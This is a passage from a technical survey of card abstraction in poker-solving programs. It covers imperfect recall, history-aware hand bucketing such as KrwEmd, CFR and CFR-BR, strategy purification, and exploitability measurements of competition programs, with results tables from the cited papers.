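Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues (2009) were the first to propose forgetting for poker, in *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall*, and they found a small improvement in limit hold'em. They also found that when players forget, some algorithms are no longer well defined and others lose their guarantees on solution quality.

A solver like CFR produces a behavioural strategy, in which the player makes a separate random choice at each information set. With a mixed strategy, the player instead picks a complete plan at random before the game and follows it throughout. With perfect recall, both kinds of strategy can achieve the same results. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but when players forget, there may be no equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

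A small game shows how this can happen. One player sees whether a coin landed heads or tails, raises a red or blue flag, and then forgets the coin. The opponent sees only the flag. Both players then secretly name a side of the coin, and the first player wins only if they are right and the opponent is wrong.

With a mixed strategy, the first player secretly chooses between two codes beforehand, "red for heads" and "red for tails", with equal probability. The player can then work out the coin from the flag, but the opponent learns nothing from it, so the player wins half the time. With a behavioural strategy, the player cannot carry a randomly chosen code from one decision to the next, so the player knows no more about the coin than the opponent does and cannot guarantee winning more than a quarter of the time.

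But for any fixed way the opponent guesses, one of the two codes wins at least half the time. So in any pair of behavioural strategies, at least one player can do better by switching, which means no such pair is an equilibrium. Poker abstractions create the same kind of situation because players remember how they bet but forget the buckets that led them to bet that way.

CFR's convergence guarantee also depends on recall. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) extends the guarantee to "well-formed" games, which are roughly those where the forgotten information has no effect on later payoffs and probabilities. One example is a dice version of poker, in which players bet after each of two private rolls and the higher total wins. A player can safely forget the separate rolls and remember only their total.

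If payoffs also depend slightly on the separate rolls, the game is only "skew well-formed". The paper still proves a limit on regret, but regret may not fall to zero with more iterations. Johanson and colleagues note that the usual poker abstractions fall outside the class for which CFR is known to converge. Solvers run CFR on them anyway, and it has worked well in practice.

Čermák, Lisý and Bosansky (2018) present two algorithms, FPIRA and CFR+IRA, that can start from any imperfect-recall abstraction because they give information back to the players where its loss causes errors.

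### What a river hand loses with its history

The 89.8 mbb/g result suggests that a hand's history is useful. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* uses two exact groupings to count how many distinctions between hands are lost without that history. Potential-aware outcome isomorphism (PAOI), described earlier, groups hands by their exact current and future results. Full-recall outcome isomorphism (FROI) also requires the hands to have been in the same PAOI class on every earlier round.

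The table shows the number of classes in hold'em, depending on how many earlier rounds count towards the grouping. The "none" column is PAOI, and the last figure before the lossless column in each row is FROI.

| Round | None | One | Two | Three | Lossless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flop | 1,137,132 | 1,241,210 | | | 1,286,792 |
| Turn | 2,337,912 | 38,938,975 | 42,040,233 | | 55,190,538 |
| River | 20,687 | 39,792,212 | 586,622,784 | 638,585,633 | 2,428,287,420 |

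The river has by far the most hands, but it has fewer classes than the flop or the turn if hands are grouped without regard to earlier rounds. No cards are left to come, so the only information about a hand is how many of the 990 possible opposing hands it beats, ties and loses to. Those three counts can add up to 990 in 491,536 ways, but only 20,687 of those occur. A starting hand, by contrast, has almost 42 billion possible continuations, as Fu, Xu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Signal Observation Models and Historical Information Integration in Poker Hand Abstraction*.

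On the turn, remembering one earlier round brings the number of classes to 93% of the FROI figure. On the river, it takes two earlier rounds to come about as close. Remembering only the turn class multiplies the number of river classes by about 1,900, but that is still just 6% of the FROI figure. Adding the flop class raises it to 92%, and adding the preflop class brings it to 100%.

These counts don't measure how much each distinction matters in play. A program with 9,000 river buckets couldn't keep even the 20,687 classes apart. But a program that ignores history doesn't favor merging hands with similar pasts, so it can put hands that reached the same strength in very different ways into the same bucket.

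### Nine Leduc hands in three classes

Leduc hold'em is small enough to show every merge. After the public card appears, the opponent can hold any of four remaining cards. The table gives wins, ties and losses against those four:

| Private card | Public jack | Public queen | Public king |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 4-0-0 | 0-1-3 | 0-1-3 |
| Queen | 0-1-3 | 4-0-0 | 2-1-1 |
| King | 2-1-1 | 2-1-1 | 4-0-0 |

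The nine hands produce only three different results, so PAOI groups them into three classes. The first contains the three pairs, which are unbeatable. The second contains both unpaired jacks and the queen with a public jack. The third contains both unpaired kings and the queen with a public king.

The third class can cause an expensive mistake. Suppose the opponent raised in the first round, and does so only with kings. A player holding a queen when the public card is a king has certainly lost, because the opponent has a pair. A player with an unpaired king is certain to split the pot, because the opponent has the same hand. Facing a pot-sized bet with no more betting to come, the player should fold the queen but call with the king. The call adds one pot and returns half of the final three, for a profit of 0.5 pot. A player who knows only the current class has to play both hands the same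 way.

The private card alone determines the first-round class, so adding that class separates the queen from the kings and gives seven second-round classes. The two unpaired jacks still share one class and the two unpaired kings share another, while every other hand has its own. These two kings are the hands from the earlier example about the opponent's range. The second round has 30 decision points, so it has 90 information sets with three classes, 210 with seven and 270 with all nine hands kept separate.

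### KrwEmd: history as part of the distance

FROI is far too large to use directly in hold'em. Its 639 million river classes would produce 3.6 trillion information sets on the river alone. It also supplies only class labels, which a program can't use to determine which classes are similar enough to merge.

*KrwEmd* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the labels with numbers. Its k-recall winrate feature lists a hand's chances of losing, tying and winning at showdown, calculated on the current round and on each of the k rounds before it. On the river, with all three earlier rounds included, the feature has twelve numbers and distinguishes 577,366,243 classes, about 90% as many as FROI does.

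The distance between two hands is a weighted sum over rounds, where j = 0 is the current round:

D(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ · EMD(xⱼ, yⱼ)

Moving probability from a loss to a tie, or from a tie to a win, counts as one step, and moving it from a loss to a win counts as two. Because there are only three outcomes in a line, the earth mover's distance is the difference in the chance of losing plus the difference in the chance of winning, which is quick to calculate exactly. K-means++ then forms the buckets.

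For example, take three hands on the third round of a game without ties, with these chances of winning:

| Hand | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

If only the third round counts, A and B are identical and A is 0.1 from C. With weights of 16, 4 and 1 for the third, second and first rounds, A is 4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.5 from B and 16 × 0.1 = 1.6 from C. A is now closer to C because both were strong on the second round, while B was weak. Raising the third round's weight from 16 to 100 would put A and C 10 apart, making A closer to B again. Fu, Xu and colleagues point out that as the current round's weight becomes extreme, the method reduces to one that ignores earlier rounds.

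The feature stays this short by omitting how a hand's strength may change on later rounds, so it can't separate a draw from a steady hand if their chances have matched on every round so far. Potential-aware methods can separate them. When history is excluded, the feature distinguishes only 79% as many classes as PAOI on the turn.

### Tests on Numeral211 hold'em

FROI and KrwEmd were both tested on Numeral211 hold'em, the game from the Embedding CFR experiments. Its deck leaves out kings, queens and jacks. Each player gets two private cards, one public card appears before each of the last two rounds, and the best three-card hand wins. The third round has 62,020 lossless classes, compared with 51,228 for FROI and 3,957 for PAOI. The 3,957 that the Embedding CFR paper gives as the lossless count is therefore the PAOI count.

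The researchers tested each grouping in two ways. In one, both players used the buckets. In the other, only one player did, while the opponent could tell all hands apart. The groupings ranked in the same order both ways.

*Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* reports that strategies based on PAOI were much more exploitable than those based on FROI, which did almost as well as lossless grouping. But FROI has thirteen times as many third-round classes as PAOI, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from using history and how much from having more buckets. The 2024 paper states that its history-based grouping came close to lossless play with only 3,957 third-round classes, but its table of counts gives 51,070, so the result is less surprising than the paper makes it look.

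The *KrwEmd* experiments remove this difference by fixing the number of buckets. In one, KrwEmd used PAOI's classes on the first two rounds and, like PAOI, had 3,957 buckets on the third. Its strategies were less exploitable than PAOI's with all four sets of weights tested. Weights of 7, 5 and 3 did best, and weights of 3, 5 and 7, which favour the earliest round, did worst.

Another experiment used 100, 225 and 396 buckets on the three rounds and compared KrwEmd with E[HS] and PAAEMD, the potential-aware method that uses earth mover's distance. Because clustering involves randomness, the researchers generated five sets of buckets for each of the other two methods. KrwEmd was clearly less exploitable than both, again with every set of weights. This time the best weights were 16, 4 and 1. Recent history therefore seems to matter more than distant history, but the best balance depends on the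 number of buckets.

The size of the advantage is uncertain because KrwEmd, E[HS] and PAAEMD differed little in the Embedding CFR experiments, which used the same game and the same numbers of buckets. The finding that history helps when the number of buckets is equal therefore needs an independent test, preferably in a larger game.

Clustering time is another obstacle. On Numeral211, E[HS] took 11 seconds on average and KrwEmd took 341. PAAEMD took 1,428 seconds even though the researchers stopped it after 1,000 iterations. Its approximate distance between two hands can depend on which hand it is measured from, so the clustering had trouble settling. KrwEmd has 51,070 third-round classes to sort in Numeral211 but 577 million on the river in hold'em. If the time grew in proportion, sorting them into just 396 buckets would take about six weeks, and 9,000 buckets would take much longer. Fu and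 colleagues suggest distributed computing and approximate methods to reduce the time.

### Between perfect recall and total forgetting

The 2013 experiment's result in favour of imperfect recall is compatible with the later work's criticism that it loses important information. In the 2013 experiment, too, forgetting made the strategy more exploitable when the number of buckets on each round stayed the same. Forgetting helped only because the redistributed version had many more buckets on the flop and turn.

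Under perfect recall, hands that were in different buckets in an earlier round can never share a river bucket, however similar they have become, and each earlier split multiplies the number of river buckets. Abstractions with total forgetting ignore history. KrwEmd lies between the two, since different histories make hands less likely to share a bucket but don't prevent it. The Numeral211 tests include no clustered perfect-recall abstraction of the same size, so they show an advantage only over methods that forget everything.

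Including history in the distance also leaves the memory budget unchanged. The program uses the longer list of features only while it builds the buckets, and the size of the abstract game still depends only on the number of buckets. A designer could therefore keep the 169-9,000-9,000-9,000 division and use history to decide which hands share a bucket.

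## Solving the bucketed game and playing the real one

Once the designer has chosen the buckets, the solver treats each one as a single hand. It keeps one row of numbers for each bucket at each point in the betting. During solving, it updates that row for every hand in the bucket, and during play, the program reads the same row for all of them. The program needs the real cards only to find the bucket and to decide who wins at showdown.

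### One row of numbers per bucket

The solver stores two tables, one for accumulated regrets and one for the running total of its strategies. Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Approximation through Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, give full pseudocode for several versions. The simplest version draws one random deal per iteration:

```
SOLVE
  regret[b, s, a] = 0 and total[b, s, a] = 0
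      for every bucket b, betting sequence s and action a
  repeat, updating each player in turn:
    deal real cards and look up each player's bucket on each round
    at every betting sequence s where the player acts:
      b = the player's bucket on this round
      p = regret matching on regret[b, s]
      v[a] = value of action a;  avg = sum of p[a] × v[a]
      regret[b, s, a] += (v[a] − avg) × opponent's chance of playing to s
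      total[b, s, a]  += p[a] × player's own chance of playing to s

PLAY
  b = bucket of the real hand
  choose a with probability total[b, s, a] / sum of total[b, s]
```

The merging happens in the line that adds to the regrets. In the earlier example, two equally likely hands with equities of 0.30 and 0.50 share a bucket and face a pot-sized bet. If one iteration covers both hands and the current strategy calls half the time, always calling would earn 0.05 pot less than that strategy with the weaker hand and 0.25 pot more with the stronger one. Both results go into the same row, which would then hold +0.20 for calling and −0.20 for folding, so the program would call with both hands on the next iteration.

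### Memory, iterations and sampling

*Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings* (Bard, Johanson and Bowling, 2014) lists the sizes of limit hold'em games in which every bucket splits again on each round. Splitting five ways gives 3.6 million information sets and takes 140 megabytes, while splitting twelve ways gives 118.7 million and takes 4.7 gigabytes.

The number of buckets has surprisingly little effect on the time per iteration. Zinkevich and colleagues drew one sequence of buckets for each player on each iteration, so the solver visited a single bucket at each of the 6,378 decision points in the betting, however many buckets the game had. But a larger game needs more iterations to reach the same accuracy, roughly in proportion to its information sets:

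| Split per round | Iterations (millions) | Hours | Exploitability within the abstract game (millibets per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 33 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 200 | 75 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 750 | 261 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 326, on four processors | 2.2 |

One processor completed about 840 iterations a second in the smallest game and 800 in the eight-way game, which is about six times larger. Four processors raised the speed to 1,700 a second. They could share the work because the game after the flop splits into independent parts, one for each preflop betting sequence.

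Johanson and colleagues' method, public chance sampling, draws only the public cards and updates every possible private hand at once. Comparing n hands with n opposing hands would normally take n² steps, but it takes only about n if the program sorts the hands by strength. In games without buckets, the method converged much faster than sampling single deals. With a five-way split it was slower, because many of the hands it updated were in the same bucket, which made much of the extra work redundant. It caught up as the splits became finer, and with a twelve-way split it was faster.

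### Tartanian7: one blade for each group of flops

A game too large for one computer has to be split across many, and communication between them can take up most of the time. Tartanian7, a no-limit program from Carnegie Mellon University, solved its abstract game on Blacklight, a supercomputer made up of smaller computers called blades. A processor core on Blacklight took 130 nanoseconds to read memory on its own blade and about a microsecond to read memory on another. If players forget their earlier buckets, the flop, turn and river buckets of a single deal may all be on different blades.

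Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm solved this in *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing* (2015) by grouping the public cards first. If flops that differ only in how the suits are labelled count as the same, there are 1,755 flops, which they sorted into 60 clusters, one per blade. For each of the last three rounds, they built 500 buckets of hands in each cluster, or 30,000 per round. They kept all 169 classes of starting hands before the flop. A player in this game forgets earlier private buckets but always remembers the flop cluster, so a single blade can handle a deal from the flop onwards. The drawback is that two river hands from different flop clusters can never share a bucket, even if they are almost identical.

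To measure how alike two flops are, Brown and colleagues started from an existing grouping with 5,000 flop buckets. For each flop i, they counted how many of the 1,176 possible private hands land in each bucket b. If that count is cᵢ(b), the distance between flops i and j is:

d(i, j) = 1 − Σ_b min(cᵢ(b), cⱼ(b)) / 1,176

An earlier method compared flops by where each preflop bucket leads, which can make nearly identical flops such as A♥K♠3♦ and A♥K♠2♦ look different. A player with 4♣3♠ has bottom pair on the first flop and no pair on the second, while the reverse is true for 4♣2♠. The new formula doesn't depend on which private hand made the pair, so these differences cancel out.

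A 61st blade, the head, stores the preflop strategy. On each iteration, it draws the private cards and works through the preflop betting. Every other blade then draws a flop from its own cluster, plays out the rest of the hand and returns a value. The head averages these values, weighting each by the number of flops in its cluster. If a cluster of 10 flops returns +2 and one of 30 flops returns −1, the weighted average is −0.25. A plain average would be +0.5 because it would give each flop in the small cluster three times the weight of a flop in the large one. An iteration took about 15 milliseconds, including only 0.06 milliseconds of communication between blades.

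Even with a restricted set of bet sizes, the abstract game had 6.6 × 10¹⁰ information sets, six times as many as any earlier no-limit program had used. At 16 bytes per action, its tables would fill about 2.9 terabytes, or 48 of the 128 gigabytes on each blade. The solver ran on 961 cores for 1,200 hours, or about 130 years on one core.

Brown and colleagues also solved a game with 5,000 buckets per later round on a single 64-core server. The distributed version won more than the single-server version against the two strongest programs of 2013 at every point they tested. Since the distributed version had both more cores and more buckets, the comparison doesn't show how much the buckets contributed.

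Tartanian7 won the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition, beating all 13 opponents by statistically significant margins and by an average of 479 mbb/g. That average mostly reflects the weakest opponents, two of which lost 1,474 and 1,819 mbb/g, about twice what a player loses by folding every hand. Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm report in *Tartanian7* that the closest rivals, Prelude, Hyperborean and Slumbot, lost only 20, 21 and 33 mbb/g.

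Programs that solve only the part of the game they have reached need far less hardware. In *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Li and Huang (2026) divide the work by information set and by point in the betting, using five processor threads and a graphics chip on one desktop machine. An iteration takes 47 to 54 milliseconds after the flop, about 3.3 times faster than on one thread. They merge only equivalent hands in their experiments.

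### Fitting the abstract game too closely

A solver adjusts its probabilities to an opponent who must also use buckets. Some of those probabilities make sense only against that opponent, and running the solver longer can make the strategy more exploitable in the real game. *Strategy Purification and Thresholding* (Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh, 2012) compares this to overfitting in statistics, where a complicated curve fits the data closely but predicts new cases badly.

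They illustrate it with a small game. One version has these winnings for the player who chooses a row:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Down | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the abstract game leaves out the opponent's option to play right, the first player chooses up a third of the time in equilibrium. Against that strategy in the real game, the opponent plays right and wins 2 on average. The first player would lose only 1 by always choosing down, the more likely action in that equilibrium.

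Thresholding sets every probability below some limit to zero and rescales the rest. With a limit of 0.15, a strategy that folds 8% of the time, calls 62% and raises 30% becomes one that never folds, calls about 67% of the time and raises about 33%. Purification goes further and always plays the most likely action, choosing at random only to break ties.

Ganzfried and colleagues generated 1.5 million random games with four actions per player and solved each one after removing one action from each player. Against an equilibrium opponent, purification improved the result in 17% of games, worsened it in 11% and made no difference in the rest. They then tested 24 bucketed strategies for Leduc hold'em against a fixed equilibrium strategy. The smallest loss among the 24 was 43.8 millibets per hand without purification and 1.9 with it. Purification helped 19 of the strategies and hurt the other five.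 In all five, at least one player had the coarsest grouping, which doesn't distinguish private cards before the public card appears.

Those tests can't detect the main danger of purification, that it makes a player predictable. Suppose a player on the river has an unbeatable hand one time in three and a worthless hand otherwise, while the opponent always holds something in between. Only the player may bet, and only the size of the pot. In equilibrium, the player bets every strong hand and a quarter of the worthless ones, the opponent calls half the time, and the player wins half the pot on average. Purification removes the bluffs. The player still wins half the pot on average against an opponent who keeps calling half the time, so a test against a fixed equilibrium strategy shows no harm. But an opponent who notices the change folds to every bet, and the player's average drops to a third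 of the pot.

Few programs in the competitions tried to detect such things. In 2010, Ganzfried and colleagues entered two no-limit programs that differed only in this last step. The purified program won the total-winnings event and beat the other, which used a threshold of 0.15, by 80 mbb/g.

The effect on exploitability was less consistent. The researchers calculated it in full limit hold'em for their own program, GS6, and for the University of Alberta's Hyperborean:

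| Threshold | GS6 (mbb/g) | Hyperborean (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 463.6 | 235.2 |
| 0.05 | 326.1 | 243.7 |
| 0.15 | 318.5 | 258.5 |
| 0.25 | 335.0 | 277.8 |
| Purified | 349.9 | 437.2 |

Purification lowered GS6's exploitability by 25% and raised Hyperborean's by 86%. Ganzfried and colleagues suggest that rounding helps more when the buckets are coarse, as GS6's probably were, because more of the small probabilities are then errors. This is plausible, but two programs from different teams are little evidence for it.

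Tartanian7 needed another adjustment because its bets came in several sizes. Suppose a strategy folds 10% of the time, calls 25% and divides the other 65% among four bet sizes, none with more than 20%. Plain purification would always call, although the strategy usually bets. Brown and colleagues therefore add up the bets first. Their program folds if folding has a probability above 0.2. Otherwise it picks the likeliest of folding, calling and betting, and for a bet, the likeliest size. They measured winnings against the two strongest programs of 2013:

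| Method | Against Hyperborean (mbb/g) | Against Slumbot (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 30 ± 32 | 10 ± 27 |
| Threshold of 0.15 | 35 ± 30 | 19 ± 25 |
| Purification | 55 ± 27 | 19 ± 22 |
| New method | 39 ± 26 | 103 ± 21 |

The whole improvement over purification comes from one opponent. The researchers also chose the 0.2 limit after seeing results against these same two programs, so the new method's lead may be smaller against other opponents.

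Rounding also corrects errors that have nothing to do with buckets. Ganzfried (2015) explains in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that Claudico, Tartanian7's successor, used higher thresholds on later rounds because the solver had sampled those rounds less and its probabilities there were less accurate. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies thresholds to a neural network that otherwise occasionally makes obvious blunders, a serious problem in games of up to 2,000 moves. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) limit their program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board, to at most its three most probable moves. It scored 70.2% in 1,000 games against a version without this limit.

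### Different buckets for each player

Most solvers give both players in the abstract game the same buckets, which is convenient because one run then produces strategies for both. But a designer with limited computer memory could give the program's side more or fewer buckets than the imagined opponent. Bard and colleagues tested every pairing of five-way, eight-way and twelve-way splits in limit hold'em. They also used CFR-BR to solve each size against an opponent whose hands were not bucketed.

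Each cell below gives exploitability in the real game, followed by average winnings against the nine strategies whose imagined opponent had buckets, all in mbb/g:

| Own split | Opponent: 5 | Opponent: 8 | Opponent: 12 | Opponent: no buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 317 / −16 | 283 / −17 | 234 / −20 | 122 / −38 |
| 8 | 380 / +1 | 313 / 0 | 256 / −2 | 101 / −23 |
| 12 | 436 / +19 | 379 / +19 | 289 / +16 | 87 / −12 |

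Giving the imagined opponent more buckets lowers a program's worst-case loss but also its winnings against typical programs. A program that uses a twelve-way split for its own hands is exploitable for 436 mbb/g if it prepared for an opponent with a five-way split, and for 87 mbb/g if it prepared for one without buckets. The safer strategy wins 31 mbb/g less on average and even loses slightly to the smallest program in the test, probably because it gives up profit to guard against attacks that bucketed opponents can't carry out.

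Giving the program more buckets raises its winnings in every column. It also raises exploitability as long as the imagined opponent has buckets, because the program uses its finer distinctions to beat an opponent who plays more crudely than a real one could. When the imagined opponent has no buckets, exploitability falls from 122 to 101 to 87 as the program gets more. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) states the theorem that explains this fall. If only one player has buckets, splitting them further can never make that player's equilibrium strategy more exploitable. The theorem's guarantee does not hold when the opponent has buckets too.

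A program with a twelve-way split that was prepared for a five-way opponent had the highest average, 19 mbb/g. It needs 2.4 gigabytes, about half the memory needed when both sides have twelve-way splits. But six of the nine strategies in the average used five-way or eight-way splits, which favours a program prepared for crude play. The symmetric twelve-way program beat it by 6 mbb/g head to head, so the better choice depends on the likely opponents.

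If the program has records of a particular opponent, the designer must also choose buckets for a model of that opponent's habits. Bard and colleagues modeled a flawed program that used eight-way splits. With 10,000 or 100,000 observed hands, a five-way model led to higher winnings than an eight-way one, even though the eight-way model matched the opponent's real buckets, because there were too few hands to fill its larger table. The eight-way model did as well as the five-way one at a million hands and better at ten million, while a twelve-way model did poorly throughout.

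## Measuring what the buckets cost in exploitability

A solver's strategy can be almost perfect for the bucketed game and still do badly in the real one. Researchers have to test the strategy in the real game to find out how good it is, and for years every available test had a serious weakness.

### Matches, equilibria and best responses

In 2008, Gilpin and Sandholm proposed three tests: matches between programs, play against an equilibrium of the real game, and play against a best response.

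Matches between programs are the easiest to run, but the results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Limit hold'em programs showed a milder version of this in 2010. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, reports that Rockhopper beat PULPO by 9 mbb/g, but PULPO beat a weaker program, Littlerock, by 125 mbb/g, while Rockhopper beat it by only 77. It isn't clear which of the two is better, and each won one of that year's two limit events.

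Testing against an equilibrium opponent avoids circular results, but many mistakes lose nothing against it. In the earlier river example, a player who stopped bluffing still won half the pot against an opponent who kept to the equilibrium. Strategies with very different weaknesses can therefore tie. Also, nobody had an equilibrium strategy to test against until Cepheus solved limit hold'em in 2015, and there is still none for no-limit.

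A best response directly measures a strategy's worst case, but nobody could compute one for full limit hold'em until 2011. It also measures only that strategy, not the buckets used to compute it, and the same buckets may allow a much better strategy than the one the solver found.

### An exact best response in limit hold'em

The conventional calculation visits every game state once. Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ of them, so a computer that processed three billion a second would need about ten years. In 2011, Johanson and colleagues cut this to 76 days of processor time with four changes:

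1. The program works through public states, each of which contains only what an onlooker could see, namely the public cards and the betting. The opponent can't see the player's cards, so the opponent's probabilities are the same whichever hand the player holds. The program looks them up once for up to 1,326 private hands, instead of once for each. The researchers estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.
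2. At showdown, the program sorts the hands by strength and keeps a running total of the probability of weaker opposing hands. It then subtracts those that contain one of the player's own cards. For n hands, this takes about n log n steps instead of the n² needed to compare every pair, and runs 7.7 times faster.
3. If the strategy treats suits alike, the program examines only one of each set of equivalent deals. This makes the tree of public states 21.5 times smaller.
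4. The game after the flop splits into 24,570 independent parts, which take about four and a half minutes each. With 72 processors, the whole job takes just over a day.

None of these changes is an approximation, so the result is exact apart from rounding.

### What the competition programs could lose

Several teams let the researchers test their 2010 competition programs, and Johanson repeated the tests in 2012. The table shows each program's exploitability and its result against that year's winner (Rockhopper in 2010, Slumbot in 2012). Hyperborean had separate 2010 entries for the elimination event and the total-winnings event.

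| Year | Program | Against the winner (mbb/g) | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hyperborean, elimination | −3 ± 2 | 135.4 |
| | Hyperborean, total winnings | −1 ± 4 | 141.4 |
| | GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237.3 |
| | Rockhopper | | 300.0 |
| | GS6 | −37 ± 6 | 318.5 |
| | PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399.4 |
| | Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 421.9 |
| 2012 | Slumbot | | 90.9 |
| | Hyperborean | −4 ± 3 | 106.0 |
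| | ZBot | −21 ± 4 | 249.4 |
| | Littlerock | −18 ± 3 | 324.2 |

All of these programs are less exploitable than a player who always folds (750 mbb/g) or always calls (1,163 mbb/g). But even Slumbot could lose nearly twice the 50 mbb/g that a professional hopes to win from a weaker player. To win the full amount, an opponent would need to know the program's complete strategy in advance.

These differences barely showed in the match results. In 2010, four programs each lost less than 10 mbb/g to Rockhopper, but their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399 mbb/g. Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean. PULPO's designers used a strategy that never randomises because they wanted to win more from weak opponents, not to keep exploitability low.

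### Solving for longer can make a strategy worse

The new calculation also let researchers track a strategy's real exploitability while CFR was running. Real exploitability fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, although exploitability within the abstract game kept falling.

*Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) reports real exploitability for two abstractions of about 57 million information sets each. With perfect recall and ten-way splits, exploitability fell to a low of 277 mbb/g after 45 minutes on a 48-core computer and later rose to 305. With imperfect recall and 9,000 buckets, it fell to 241 within the first hour and later rose to 289.

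This is the overfitting described earlier. Stopping early helps a little, but the designer has to calculate real exploitability repeatedly to know when to stop.

Another result from 2011 suggests that an equilibrium of the abstract game is the wrong target. The researchers solved the game with the winner's payoff raised by a few percent, which tends to make a strategy more aggressive. With a bonus of 4%, exploitability in the real game was 261.2 mbb/g, compared with 267.2 for the solution with correct payoffs. The false payoffs may have cancelled some of the errors from bucketing.

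### CFR-BR: solving against an opponent without buckets

Johanson and colleagues' 2012 paper introduced CFR-BR, which searches directly for the least exploitable strategy that a set of buckets allows. If S is the set of strategies that play all hands in a bucket alike, the problem is:

minimise over σ in S: the most that any opponent, with or without buckets, can win from σ

Ordinary CFR gives both players buckets, so it doesn't solve this problem. Running CFR with buckets for one player only would solve it, but the opponent's tables would take 140 terabytes in limit hold'em. CFR-BR avoids storing them. In its simplest form, each iteration has three steps:

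1. The bucketed player sets a current strategy by regret matching, as in ordinary CFR.
2. The opponent, who can tell all hands apart, computes a best response to that strategy.
3. The bucketed player updates its regrets against this response, and the program then discards the response.

CFR's convergence proof requires only that each player's average regret shrink towards zero. An opponent who plays a best response on every iteration never has positive regret, so the proof still applies. After T iterations with perfect recall, the exploitability of the bucketed player's average strategy exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

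Δ · |I| · √|A| / √T

where Δ is the range of possible payoffs, |I| is the number of information sets the bucketed player has, and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them. Four times as many iterations therefore halve the limit.

Even the fast best-response computation takes 76 processor-days, far too long to run on every iteration. The practical version splits the game at the turn. Before the turn, the opponent learns by ordinary CFR, which is feasible because the first two rounds are small. On each iteration, the program draws one flop and one turn card and computes an exact best response for the rest of that deal. The opponent's tables take only 1.07 gigabytes on a 48-core computer. Splitting the game at the flop takes 56.6 gigabytes and converges more slowly.

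### Two separate losses

Researchers can use CFR-BR to divide a strategy's exploitability into two parts. The first is the loss that remains in the best strategy the buckets can express, and the second is the loss added by solving the game against a bucketed opponent.

To check the method, the researchers used a two-round version of limit hold'em that ends after the flop betting. It has 94 million information sets after suit merging, few enough for CFR to solve with an unbucketed opponent. CFR-BR reached the same exploitability as that direct solution. The table shows the results for this game and for full limit hold'em, in mbb/g:

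| Game | Buckets | Both players bucketed | Only the program bucketed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds | 5-way splits, perfect recall | 143.9 | 81.3 | 62.6 |
| Two rounds | 570, imperfect recall | 102.9 | 25.4 | 77.5 |
| Limit hold'em | 10-way splits, perfect recall | 305.0 | 92.6 | 212.4 |
| Limit hold'em | 9,000, imperfect recall | 289.3 | 60.7 | 228.6 |

In full limit hold'em, the bucketed opponent accounts for 70% of the loss with perfect recall and 79% with imperfect recall. Most of the exploitability that researchers measured in 2011 was therefore avoidable without changing the buckets. With imperfect recall, CFR-BR might not find the best strategy, so the share due to the buckets could be smaller than the remaining 21%.

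The safer strategies win less in ordinary matches. They lost between 17 and 26 mbb/g to CFR strategies with the same buckets. Bard and colleagues later found the same trade-off when they gave the imagined opponent more buckets.

### Twelve abstractions of the same size

In 2013, Johanson and colleagues used CFR-BR to compare twelve ways of building buckets for limit hold'em. For the first three rounds, they used percentile buckets, clustering by earth mover's distance, or clustering by OCHS, which measures a hand's strength against eight groups of opposing hands. For the river, they used percentile buckets or OCHS. They tested each of the six combinations twice, once with perfect recall and ten-way splits, and once with imperfect recall, a separate bucket for each of the 169 starting hands, and 9,000 buckets on each later round.

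The researchers ran CFR on each of these equal-sized games for four days and CFR-BR for eight, on a 48-core computer. Each pair of CFR strategies then met in the 10-million-hand matches mentioned earlier. "Average win" is a strategy's mean result against the other eleven, and all figures are in mbb/g:

| Recall | First three rounds | River | Average win | Exploitability, CFR | Exploitability, CFR-BR |
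|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Percentile | Percentile | −8.1 | 288.9 | 89.6 |
| | Percentile | OCHS | −7.7 | 289.2 | 90.4 |
| | Earth mover's | Percentile | −6.4 | 281.6 | 90.7 |
| | Earth mover's | OCHS | −5.3 | 282.9 | 84.0 |
| | OCHS | Percentile | −23.9 | 335.9 | 105.4 |
| | OCHS | OCHS | −23.3 | 330.3 | 105.5 |
| Imperfect | Percentile | Percentile | +1.4 | 358.2 | 94.8 |
| | Percentile | OCHS | +7.3 | 318.2 | 85.3 |
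| | Earth mover's | Percentile | +15.1 | 339.9 | 80.6 |
| | Earth mover's | OCHS | +21.2 | 282.4 | 64.8 |
| | OCHS | Percentile | +11.9 | 355.9 | 88.5 |
| | OCHS | OCHS | +17.8 | 291.6 | 73.1 |

Every strategy with imperfect recall beat every strategy with perfect recall, by between 6.5 and 39.9 mbb/g. The six imperfect-recall strategies also ranked in a clear order when they played each other. Each cell in the next table shows how much the row's strategy won from the column's. The labels give the method for the first three rounds, then the method for the river. "EMD" means earth mover's distance, and "PCT" means percentile buckets.

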